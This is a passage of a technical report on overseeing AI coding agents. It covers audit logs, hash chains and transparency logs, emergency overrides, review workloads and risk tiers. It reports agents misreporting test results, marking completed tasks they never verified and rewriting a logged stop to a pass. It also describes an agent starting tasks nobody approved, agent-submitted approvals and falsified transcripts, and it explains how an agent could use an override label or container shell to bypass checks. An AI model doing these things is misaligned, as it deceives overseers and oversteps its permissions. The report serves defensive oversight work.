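The rule is useful because it requires a company to decide in advance what each signature means. But the check is then only as reliable as the sources the profiles trust. If the company trusts its hosting platform to establish human authority, and an administrator has registered a bot as a member of staff, the bot's approval will pass. Koch's design doesn't cover fraudulent decisions by authorised people or collusion among the trusted services. He has published reference code with tests, but no evidence that the design reduces failures in production.

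### Approving a saved infrastructure plan

The limiter also depends on infrastructure outside its image. Suppose `orders-coder` suggests doubling the orders database from 4 processors to 8. Many teams describe such resources in configuration files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the live system match. Terraform can separate the decision from the change:

1. The pipeline asks Terraform for a plan. Terraform compares the files with the live system and its own record of what exists, and saves a list of intended actions.
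2. Brandt reads the list and approves it. The pipeline stores the saved file's digest with his approval.
3. The pipeline checks the digest and has Terraform carry out that file, without working out a new list.

If the pipeline made a fresh plan in the third step, the tool might carry out a different list of changes from the one Brandt approved. The plan is also better evidence than the diff, because a one-line edit can force Terraform to delete a database and create a new one, which the plan marks as a replacement. If anyone had required a reviewed plan in the Kiro case, a second person could have seen the words "delete and recreate" before the outage.

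A saved plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. If a colleague uses Terraform to change something else in the meantime, Terraform updates its record and will reject the saved plan as stale. But if the colleague raises the database to 16 processors by hand on the cloud provider's website during Saturday's sale, Terraform's record stays the same. Terraform doesn't compare that record with the live system again before carrying out a saved plan, so on Monday it would set the database to 8 processors. This would halve the database's capacity, although Brandt approved the plan to double it. The digest would still match because the file hasn't changed.

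Koch recommends a final check, immediately before any consequential change, of the digest, the policy, the approver's current authority and whether someone has already used the approval. For infrastructure, the shop should also check the state of the live system. The pipeline can make a second plan just before the change and compare its actions with the approved ones. If the first plan showed a change from 4 to 8 and the second shows 16 to 8, Brandt has to decide again. A brief gap remains between the comparison and the change, but the shop can narrow it by blocking manual changes while the pipeline runs.

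Koch also separates permission to act from the action and its outcome. If the connection breaks while the provider is resizing the database, the pipeline may report a failure even though the database has changed. An auditor therefore needs both the approved plan and a later reading of the database's actual size. But the shop can't hand over the plan file as is, because it may contain passwords in plain text.

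### Emergency overrides

The strict policy will eventually block something urgent. For example, the limiter might be rejecting paying customers at three in the morning, when nobody else on the orders team is awake to review the fix. If the shop has no official override, engineers will be tempted to keep a private one, such as an administrator's key in somebody's notes.

GitHub introduced a "break glass" override for deployment rules in March 2023. Administrators have it by default, but a company can turn it off for individual environments. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator opens the waiting run, selects the environments, enters a comment, and clicks "I understand the consequences, start deploying". Because the job can run after either an administrator's override or a reviewer's approval, an auditor can't assume that a reviewer approved a completed deployment.

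In Binary Authorization, the override is a label in the workload's description. Google Cloud automatically logs every use, even if the image would have passed, according to its *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. It also publishes a query that finds the label in requests to create or update workloads. Because some overridden images would have passed, a count of these events can exceed the number of images that broke the rules. To identify those that did, an auditor would compare the events with the enforcement status, which Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists among the details recorded for each deployment.

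The override label is useful in an emergency, but it is risky when an agent is allowed to write deployment files. The agent could add the label to get past a refusal, much as it might try another command after one fails. The log would show the override only after the image had started. The shop should add a second admission rule that refuses the label from any agent's account.

Koch proposes that the record of an exception should read "waived" and never "pass". The exception must come from an authenticated person and apply to a specific change for a limited time. For the fix at three in the morning, the shop might store:

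```
image:      sha256:b82e…
decision:   waived
rule:       approval by a second person
granted by: a.lind, emergency role
reason:     limiter refusing normal traffic
expires:    2026-10-18 12:00 UTC
```

Koch doesn't allow anyone to waive the check of the image's identity. Lind can skip the second approval, but the record must still show exactly which image she started. An admission controller won't stop the container on its own at the noon expiry time, so somebody has to review the fix or roll it back by then, and the shop needs an alert to remind them.

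### Changes that avoid the pipeline

An engineer or agent with direct access to the cluster doesn't need the deployment job. How much this matters depends on the kind of access.

If `orders-coder` had permission to create workloads, it could submit an image straight from its shell. This would bypass Brandt's deployment approval, but admission control would still refuse an unreviewed image. Permission to open a shell inside a running container is more troublesome, because the agent could edit the limiter's code there and restart the program. The container would still have come from image `71d0…`, and every attestation for that image would remain valid, but the image would no longer match the code serving customers. A rule that only checks images at startup can't detect this. The shop could forbid such shells in production or make the container's files read-only.

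A cluster administrator can delete the admission policy, run an image it would have blocked, and then restore the policy. Anyone who controls a machine in the cluster can start a container there without sending a request through Kubernetes. An organization should therefore give agents neither kind of access, and should reserve routine write access for the pipeline's own identity.

Even then, the claim that only the pipeline can deploy relies on access settings, which are easy to get wrong and can change from one day to the next. SLSA advises companies to require explicit attestations for each artifact and not to infer its security from how they configured a platform. The shop can also follow this advice after deployment, using a monitor that regularly checks each running image for valid provenance and a review of the same commit. The monitor would detect an image that someone started while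 the policy was missing, as long as the image was still running. It would miss the edited limiter inside an approved container, so the shop would also need a log of the commands that people and agents ran there.

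## Logs that an outsider can check

If the shop logs the commands that people and agents run in its containers, its administrators can usually edit that log. The agent's session log is even weaker evidence because it is a file on Lind's laptop. Both logs would be far more useful to an outsider who could tell whether anyone had altered them and find the entries for a particular commit.

### What belongs in a session log

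Git's history of the limiter doesn't include the prompt, the name of the model, the files the agent read before writing the code, or the attempts it discarded. A bill of materials, the list of components that some companies publish with their software, doesn't provide this information either. Kainan and Hershman note that a customer can use one to find which products contain a vulnerable library, but not which session added the library or whether anyone reviewed it.

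The proposed session log format requires only an identifier, the name and version of the harness, and at least one event with its time. Naming the model is optional, which is odd for a record of what an AI system did. A log that includes the model can list both the one the harness requested and the one that responded, since a provider may use a particular dated version to serve a request for a general name such as `claude-opus-4-8`. Even with the right version, an auditor can't recreate a lost session by running the prompt again, because the agent may take different steps.

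Each tool call produces two events, one with the arguments before the call and one with the result afterwards. The second, which shows whether the call succeeded, is easy to leave out. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a study of 45 sessions with a coding agent, found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits had no successful result. A log of requests alone would show all 40 as changes to the code.

The format also has an event for the model's reasoning text. An auditor should treat that text as cautiously as the Replit agent's account of its "panic".

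### Binding the log to the commit

Harnesses already keep transcripts. But an auditor who starts from commit `e5a3…` on the main branch can't easily find the right ones if none of them names that commit. Agentic Process Evidence, Kainan and Hershman's proposed format, supplies the link in an in-toto attestation. For the limiter, a simplified version might contain:

```
subject:    commit e5a3… on main
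process:    code-development
harness:    shop-harness 2.3
model:      requested claude-opus-4-8
            used claude-opus-4-8-20260701
sessions:   logs/s-0411.json   sha256: 6b1e…
            logs/s-0412.json   sha256: 90c4…
tools:      Read, Write, Bash
context:    development-guidelines.md   sha256: 3b1f…
task:       orders service slows down during sales
owner:      a.lind
reviewers:  t.brandt
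result:     COMPLETED
```

A collector attached to the harness would produce and use it as follows:

1. During the work, the collector copies the agent's events into session logs that the agent can't edit.
2. When the commit exists on the main branch, the collector uploads the logs to a registry, computes their digests and signs the attestation.
3. At a later gate, such as deployment, a program fetches the attestation for the commit, checks the signature and recomputes the digest of each log. It blocks the change if the attestation is missing or a digest differs.

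The shop can also follow the link from sessions to commits. If it learns in December that an attacker had compromised one of its tool servers, it can search for the sessions that used the server and then find the commits they affected. An auditor can use the digest of the guidelines to check which version of the company's rules the agent received, but not whether the agent followed them.

The format is weaker as evidence of human review. It requires an owner but not a reviewer, except in the profile for human-in-the-loop development, where the owner is also the reviewer. The shop would therefore be choosing to add Brandt's name, and the collector would be copying it from somewhere else. The hosting platform's review attestation is better evidence of his approval because the platform received the approval directly.

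JFrog also sells the registry that holds the logs in Kainan and Hershman's examples, and they report no use of the format in practice.

### Hash chains and missing last entries

The digest in the attestation protects a session log only after the collector computes and signs it. Someone could edit the log before then, and a log of container commands has no natural end at which to sign it. A hash chain protects such a log entry by entry. If e(i) is the i-th entry and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the logging program computes

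h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each value therefore depends on its own entry and on every earlier one. The agent's session on the morning of Brandt's review might end like this:

```
i    time      entry                                h(i)
41   10:47:12  load test: failed                    d20b…
42   10:49:55  edit: floor 0.1 -> 0.01              5c7e…
43   10:50:06  push: commit c07a…                   83af…
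44   10:52:31  load test: failed                    1e96…
45   10:52:40  reply: "The load test passes now."   f4d8…
```

Suppose someone at the shop changes entry 44 to "passed" to hide the second failure. The hash of `83af…` and the new entry is no longer `1e96…`, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. In a similar test, Khan and Kumar K S changed the status of one event in the middle of a chained log of 42,398 events from real sessions, and the check detected it.

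Khan and Kumar K S tested only for a forger who changes an entry without updating the hashes. A hash function has no secret key, so anyone who can change entry 44 can also recompute h(44) and h(45) and store the new values. Checking the whole log took them 0.34 seconds on a laptop, and recomputing it would take a forger about as long. The shop can prevent this kind of forgery by having a separate machine sign each value with a key that the forger can't reach.

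Signatures don't help if the forger deletes the last entries. Without entries 44 and 45, the values h(1) to h(43) and the remaining signatures are still correct, so the log looks like a session that ended with the push at 10:50. Nothing in it can reveal the loss, because the logging program computed h(43) before entry 44 existed.

Someone outside the shop needs the latest value to detect the deletion. If an auditor received "entry 45, `f4d8…`" at 10:53, the shop can't later present a log with 43 entries, or one in which the second load test passed, without the auditor noticing. The value is 32 bytes long and reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. But it protects only the entries that exist when the shop hands it over. A company that hands over the value once an hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

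### Merkle trees and transparency logs

An auditor who holds only `f4d8…` needs every entry from number 12 onwards to check entry 12. This is easy in a session with 45 entries but impractical in a public log with millions of entries from many companies.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. With four entries:

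a = H(e1), b = H(e2), c = H(e3), d = H(e4)

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that e3 is in the tree, the log's operator supplies d and H(a, b). The auditor computes c from e3, then H(c, d), then the root, and compares the result with the root they already have. This proof needs two digests, and each doubling of the log adds one. A proof for a log of a million entries, or about 2^20, therefore needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Another short proof can show that today's tree begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order, which means the operator has only added new entries.

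A transparency log is usually a Merkle tree whose operator publishes signed roots. The operator could still keep two trees and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this equivocation. Some logs guard against it with witnesses, independent organisations that sign a root only if it extends the last one they signed. The operator would then need the witnesses' help to maintain a second tree.

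Lind's commit-signing tool from the earlier example would record its signatures in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The shop could record its chain values there too. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a proposal for signed receipts of agents' actions, described two practical limits as of May 2026. The second version of Rekor adds entries in batches, so a proof may take a while to arrive. Searches cover only certain fields, so an auditor may have no direct way to request every entry about one agent.

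A blockchain can serve the same purpose. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, stored digests of successive versions of a code base on a public test network and estimated the fees at $0.0018 to $0.0035 per entry. The trial made only 14 entries on that network. For anyone who only needs to prove when something existed, Santos recommends Rekor or OpenTimestamps (a free service that anchors digests in Bitcoin) because they are cheaper and more mature.

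The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, is standardising transparency logs under the name SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues works like this:

1. An issuer, such as the shop's hosting platform, signs a statement.
2. The transparency service checks the signed statement's metadata against its registration policy, for example a list of permitted issuers.
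3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it.
4. Anyone with the statement, the receipt and the relevant public keys can check both later.

The issuer may encrypt the statement, so the shop could register Brandt's approval without publishing it. The service therefore can't be expected to check whether Brandt approved anything.

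The SCITT architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. The working group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows that on 23 November the programming interface for these services was awaiting publication and the IETF's steering group was reviewing one receipt format. It also lists more than a dozen proposals for recording agents' sessions, actions or approvals, all of them individual drafts that the working group had not adopted. A company can build on the general architecture now, but SCITT has no agreed format for recording what an agent did.

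### Integrity, completeness and truth

These techniques protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since someone signed or submitted it. An auditor also wants the log to include every relevant event and the entries to be true, but a signature doesn't ensure either.

Figuera points out that a log's operator can leave receipts out of its results without failing any cryptographic check. If a log contains twenty receipts about an agent and the operator returns ten, all ten will pass. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but it doesn't show that the operator returned every matching one. He suggests three remedies: the operator can sign a statement that the results are complete, the reader can download the whole log, or the issuer can submit each receipt to several independent logs.

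These remedies work only for receipts that somebody submitted. If Lind runs another agent outside the shop's harness, there may be no receipt to check. Kainan and Hershman's gate would block a commit with no session logs, but if a commit came from two sessions and the collector recorded only one, the gate wouldn't detect the gap. The shop can catch some of these cases by comparing records from different systems. If the hosting platform lists three pushes from `orders-coder` and the session logs contain only two, a log is missing or incomplete.

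It is harder to check whether a log is true. Kainan and Hershman's sample session log records that the agent wrote a rate limiter, but the digest listed for the finished file, which begins with `e3b0c442`, is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The digest is presumably a placeholder, since the examples don't come from a real deployment, but a signature over that log would still be valid. Kainan and Hershman also report that, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, reviewers of the incident found falsified tool calls in some transcripts.

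Santos says that his blockchain-based log makes later rewriting, back-dating and silent deletion detectable, but that an operator can still fabricate an entry before committing it.

An accurate log can also contain false statements. Entry 45 in the shop's log accurately records the agent's reply, but entry 44 shows that the reply is false. An auditor who searched the log only for the word "passes" would get the wrong answer.

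### Who writes the record

The best way to check that a log is accurate is to compare it with another observer's record of the same event, so it matters which program writes each log.

| Who writes it | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own summary of the work | Whatever the model omits or invents | The agent, or anyone who can manipulate it |
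| The harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | What a program does after the harness starts it | Whoever controls the machine |
| A proxy | Calls that pass through it | Local edits, shell commands and direct connections | Whoever operates the proxy |
| The receiving service | Requests that reach it | The prompt and all local work | Whoever operates the service |

The harness has the fullest view of the agent's actions, but if it runs on Lind's laptop, Lind and possibly the agent can interfere with it. The collector in Agentic Process Evidence may read the harness's events or transcript, or sit on the network path as a proxy. In every case, Kainan and Hershman require the log store and signing key to be out of the agent's reach.

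*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that intercepts each of an agent's actions, decides whether to allow it, and writes a receipt that records the action together with its context, the decision and the outcome. The context is useful because an agent may be allowed to read the customer database and to send e-mail, but sending an e-mail right after reading the database could be a data leak. Two separate log entries marked "allowed" wouldn't make that obvious.

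Errico's system can be built as a proxy between the agent and its tools. If the network allows no other route, the agent can't bypass it. But the proxy doesn't receive the model's reasoning, and it receives the user's original request only if the application passes it on. It also doesn't capture shell commands, changes to local files or direct database connections. This is a serious gap for coding agents, since running terminal commands and reading files were the most common tool calls in Khan and Kumar K S's sessions. A proxy would be a sensible place to record the orders agent's calls to production, but the shop would still need the harness's log to see how the agent wrote the limiter.

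Errico's alternative is to put the recorder inside the agent's runtime, where it can access much more context. In either case, he assumes that the recording system is trustworthy, and writes that compromising it would undermine all its guarantees.

Figuera objects that most such recorders belong to the company that runs the agent, which may have reasons to change the record. He wants the service that receives a call to write the receipt. If the shop's agent pushed a commit to a hosting platform that used his protocol, the steps would be:

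1. The agent presents its access token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The platform handles the push and writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. The platform encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a transparency log.
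4. The owner later searches the log with a digest of the token, checks the platform's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The agent can't forge this receipt because it never holds the platform's key. The platform could put a false time in the receipt, but it can't choose when the log adds the entry. Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after someone reported the platform's key as stolen. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding communication with the log, and each receipt is under half a kilobyte.

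A false receipt is still possible if the platform colludes with whoever runs the agent. An agent that edits files on a laptop without calling any service leaves no receipts. The design is also harder for a regulator to use, because it protects an owner from a dishonest operator. If the shop under investigation is the owner, the regulator needs its cooperation to read the receipts.

The larger obstacle is that, as Figuera acknowledged in May, no service had adopted the protocol or had an inherent reason to. Until that changes, the shop has to rely on the ordinary audit logs of its hosting platform and cloud provider. These are still worth comparing with the harness's log, because someone who wanted to hide the 10:50 push would have to change records at two companies.

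### Unverified edits in 45 sessions

Session logs can also show whether an agent checked its own work. To measure this, Khan and Kumar K S, both at Intel, used every transcript of Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor on Khan's workstation from 23 April to 5 October 2026. They divided the 45 sessions, which contained 20,577 tool calls, into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Of these episodes, 893 changed code.

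They then wrote rules to identify any check after an episode's last code edit. Compiling the code, running a test, running the changed script and looking at the result in a browser all counted as checks. The first version labelled 42.1% of the 893 episodes as unverified. Khan read a random sample of 30 and found that the rules had missed real checks, such as scripts with "test" in a temporary file name. After further revisions and samples, the fourth version labelled 25.1% as unverified.

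In the last samples, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were correct. To estimate the true share, Khan and Kumar K S kept the correct part of the first group and added the errors from the second:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About one in four code-changing episodes ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Checks were missing more often for items on the agent's to-do lists. Of the 322 items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion. The agent mostly checked its work by running the changed program, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests.

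These figures come from one developer and one product, and Khan judged the samples from his own sessions. He may have tested some changes by hand, which the transcripts wouldn't show. But the rules detect only that a check ran, so even a failed test counts as verification. The shop's session would pass because of the failed load test in entry 44. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot and don't claim that the rate holds elsewhere.

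When an agent reports that it has finished, the shop should look for the check itself and its result. The review tool could find the last edit in the session log and show Brandt the result of every test that ran after it. He would then see that the load test failed after commit C, whatever the agent reported.

### Secrets, personal data and access

Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from the same transcripts, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Many may be harmless, but 208 closely matched the format of real access tokens, including five different tokens. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were human prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and the arguments of its tool calls, so telling developers not to paste passwords into prompts would solve only a small part of the problem.

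Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use the tokens in it. If the shop gave an auditor Lind's raw transcripts, it might also give the auditor Lind's access to the hosting platform. The separate identities for Lind and her agent would then prove much less.

Khan and Kumar K S's prototype filters the data before storing it, dropping prompts, replies, commands and file contents, and replacing file paths with digests. The resulting log is a fifth of the size of the transcripts. A search found no credentials in it, as expected with so little text left. An auditor could use the log to count unverified edits, but without the prompts, a patent lawyer couldn't use it to find out who thought of tying the limit to the queue.

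The shop could keep two records instead. The first would be a small chained log of each event's time, type and content digest, which auditors could copy freely. The second would hold the encrypted content, which few people could read. The shop should still remove credentials before storing anything, and replace any that have already reached a log.

Keeping the content separate also makes deletion possible. Suppose the agent reads a failed order while debugging and copies the customer's address into the session. The shop can delete the address without breaking the hash chain only if the chain contains a digest instead of the address itself. For short or predictable data, the logging program should add a long random value before hashing. Otherwise, someone could hash every likely address until one matched the digest. The shop would delete the random value together with the address.

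Publishing content makes mistakes harder to undo. Santos stores the code and prompts themselves on a public file network, where he treats them as permanent. He says a production system must scan for secrets before publishing, which his prototype doesn't do. Although the receipts in Figuera's log are encrypted, anyone who reads the log can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token.

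Access to the full content needs its own rules. The agent should be able to add entries through the collector but not read or change old ones, because an old session may contain another project's secrets or hostile text from a web page. Lind may need to read her own sessions, but she shouldn't administer the store that holds them. An auditor usually needs only the sessions behind a particular commit. The shop should log who opened which transcript.

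Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to delete transcripts early, but the law sometimes sets minimum retention periods. Khan's raw files for more than five months of work took up about 76 megabytes. If the shop deletes a transcript after 90 days and a dispute begins a year later, the attestation still identifies the missing session by its digest. An auditor could use the digest to check any copy that turned up, but not to reconstruct the session.

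## Which changes people review, and how well

The shop's logs show that Brandt approved commit `c07a…` at 10:58, eight minutes after the agent pushed it. Whether he could have read it carefully depends partly on how many other pull requests were waiting for him that morning. Agents can add pull requests to a reviewer's queue much faster than a company can add reviewers.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

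The most detailed figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year.

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI doesn't account for all the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, and found that output after adoption was about 1.46 times as high. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects,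 neither significant at the 5% level.

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
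| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the same months as the totals, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but roughly nine times as many pull requests were reviewed by no person. The unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

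Two measures showed no decline in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that is hard to maintain. The reviews that disappeared may have caught few problems, or the damage from losing them may take longer to appear. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code bases, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output.

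Recorded review is similarly scarce in public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. They point out that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

Companies often respond by using AI to review the code as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, suggests that developers adopt AI reviewers because they have too much to review. It found no evidence that AI review solves this problem.

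### Reviewer hours against agent output

A hypothetical sum for the shop shows the size of the gap. If p pull requests arrive each week and a careful review takes m minutes, the team needs p × m / 60 hours. If n reviewers each have h hours a week for reviewing, it has n × h. Suppose that a careful review takes 30 minutes, that each reviewer has five hours, and that pull requests and reviewers grow at the rates that He and colleagues measured:

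| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 50 | 155 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 9 |
| Hours needed | 25 | 77.5 |
| Hours available | 30 | 45 |

The team can review 90 of the 155 pull requests carefully, give all 155 about 17 minutes each, or limit the agents to 90 a week. An approval record would not show which option the team chose.

The real gap could be wider, because the median pull request at the company in the study grew from 35 to 61 lines. If reading time grew in proportion, a careful review would take 52 minutes and the team would need 135 hours, three times what it has. AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no such difference.

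But the sum treats every change alike, and spending half an hour reviewing a new field in an internal log leaves less time to review the limiter. Most proposals for using reviewers better therefore start by sorting changes by risk.

### Risk tiers in the GAIE framework

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes GAIE, a system that sorts code changes into tiers at banks and other regulated companies. In tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, and later authorises the deployment. In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the deployment. In tier 3, the change is deployed automatically and the company monitors the result.

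Four properties of the task determine its tier:

| Dimension | Possible values | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | How closely the code affects customers |
| Reversibility | Irreversible, partial, full | Whether the company can undo the change without harming customers |
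| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | What data the agent works with |

A program applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If the regulatory impact is strategic, as with credit approval, the task goes to tier 1.
2. If the code faces customers directly, it goes to tier 2.
3. If it affects customers indirectly and involves personal data, it goes to tier 2.
4. If it affects customers indirectly and is irreversible, it goes to tier 2.
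5. If the program's confidence in its classification is below a set threshold, the task goes to tier 1.
6. If the code is connected to a strategic function, it goes to tier 1 when the connection is direct and to tier 2 when other components lie between them.
7. Everything else goes to tier 3.

One of Kang's examples is a rate limit for a bank's customers, which the second rule assigns to tier 2. The shop's limiter would also go to tier 2, so Brandt would see it only when it was ready to deploy.

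Each tier must also leave certain evidence:

| Evidence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification log, trace of the agent's work, tests, security scans, monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity of the human reviewer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorisation to deploy | Signed | Signed | Automatic |
| Approval of the approach, with times and reasons | Yes | No | No |

Tier 1 and tier 2 differ only in the last row. That row comes from Kang's description of tier 1, because his table of required evidence leaves it out. A company that worked from Kang's table could collect the same evidence for both tiers and later be unable to prove that anyone had approved the approach in advance.

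### Where the GAIE rules fail

Under the printed rules, raising one of the four risks can lower the level of oversight, though Kang claims it never can. Suppose a bank's agent changes an internal program that prepares income figures for the credit approval service, and the bank has classified the program as non-strategic. Rule 6 sends the task to tier 1 because the program feeds that service directly. If the bank starts showing the same figures to customers in its app, rule 2 applies first and sends the task to tier 2, so nobody has to approve the approach any more even though the code carries more risk.

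Uncertain classifications have the same problem. Rule 5 sends an internal task classified with low confidence to tier 1, but a customer-facing task never reaches that rule. Kang's argument for the claim assumes the rules run from strictest to most lenient, but two rules that can lead to tier 1 come after three that lead to tier 2. His separate claim that uncertain tasks always get the strictest oversight is wrong for the same reason.

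The rules also have a gap in the lowest tier. If an agent writes a script that permanently deletes old staff records, the task is internal, but it is irreversible and involves personal data. Rules 3 and 4 cover only code that affects customers indirectly, so the script can go to tier 3 with no human approval, even though Kang describes that tier as being for tasks where every dimension indicates low impact.

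The ordering problem is easy to fix by having the program evaluate every rule and use the strictest result. Closing the gap requires a new rule for irreversible changes to personal data. A company that adopts any such system should test it with pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect, since that would have exposed the ordering problem in a few minutes.

### The 84–97% estimate

Kang estimates that GAIE preserves 84–97% of the speed of coding agents without such controls. This is a calculation from assumed values and not a measurement. In the middle scenario, 70% of tasks are in tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in tier 1 and keep 55%:

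0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91.1%

The other two scenarios use more pessimistic and more optimistic values. Kang says he has no data from a company using the system.

The estimate also leaves out waiting time. If the shop's 155 weekly changes followed the middle scenario, and each tier 1 change needed two reviews, the team would have to do 62 reviews, which would take 31 hours. It has 45 hours, so the tiers would solve its problem. But most of what the orders team builds faces customers. With 60% of changes in tier 2 and 10% in tier 1, reviews would take 62 hours. The formula would still give 86%, because it assumes that a reviewer is always free.

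### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Sorting changes helps only if people then judge the ones that reach them. They are less likely to do so when their attention declines as requests pile up (approval fatigue) or when they rely too much on what a machine produces (automation bias). The EU's AI Act also names automation bias as a danger.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their early and late reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would better agents, or reviewers who had learned which pull requests to pick up. To try to rule out improvement in a single agent, the study looked at 108 people who had reviewed the work of at least two, but several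 agents could have improved at once. The approval rates also don't show whether the later approvals were wrong.

At one financial technology start-up, it is unclear whether people made the approval decisions at all. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied the company after it required someone other than the author to approve each merge. Of 263 merges under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, according to a summary by Abdo and Brom (2026) in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. Agents were also involved in the engineers' approvals, though one engineer's approvals stated that a person had checked the agents' findings. That engineer left the line-by-line reading and the tests to agents and the pipeline, and described the remaining work as deciding whether to block a change or approve it with a condition.

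An auditor who read only the approval records would find a non-author's approval on all 71 of those merges and would probably conclude that a second person had looked at each one. The division of labour may still be sensible, and a median of 6.5 approvals per reviewer per day isn't obviously too many. The study covers one small company and includes Manji's own approvals.

Abdo and Brom studied their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work in seven projects, ranging from scientific software to books. The user had to approve each stage before the next began. During execution, an orchestrating agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory after each block of tasks, and had to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work after only four of them. After one of the other seven, it logged a stop and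 seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued.

In the same project, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors vaguely asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks. A second agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the first edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors later had the replacement reversed. An auditor would find a question, a reply and then the action, and could mistake this for approval without reading what the reply said.

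False alarms also caused trouble. Six of the 11 flagged changes came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage. In one project, that program made all the flagged changes, and work resumed under the authors' instruction to continue without asking at each step. They may have had good reasons, but the effect resembles switching Claude Code to auto mode halfway through a session.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code do the analysis. They had no comparison without the controls, so they can't say what the controls prevented. Their cases still show how a written record can contain an approval that nobody meant to give.

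People may review changes more carefully if they have to answer for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Requiring a reviewer's signature might have some of this effect, but probably not if the reviewer expects never to be asked about it.

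### Time spent and rejection rates

The time a reviewer takes before approving a change is the easiest signal to collect. Someone who approves 600 changed lines after 20 seconds hasn't read them, but a long delay is very little evidence that they have.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, found that accepted changes closed in a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones in 24.3. Some of the slow rejections came from the coding agent Devin, which closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, and one of these closed after 209.8 hours without any human comment. The longer median therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people think harder before rejecting a change. At Manji's start-up, the median time from opening to merging rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours while agents were doing much of the reading. Manji doesn't draw conclusions from the delay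 because the company changed several other things at the same time.

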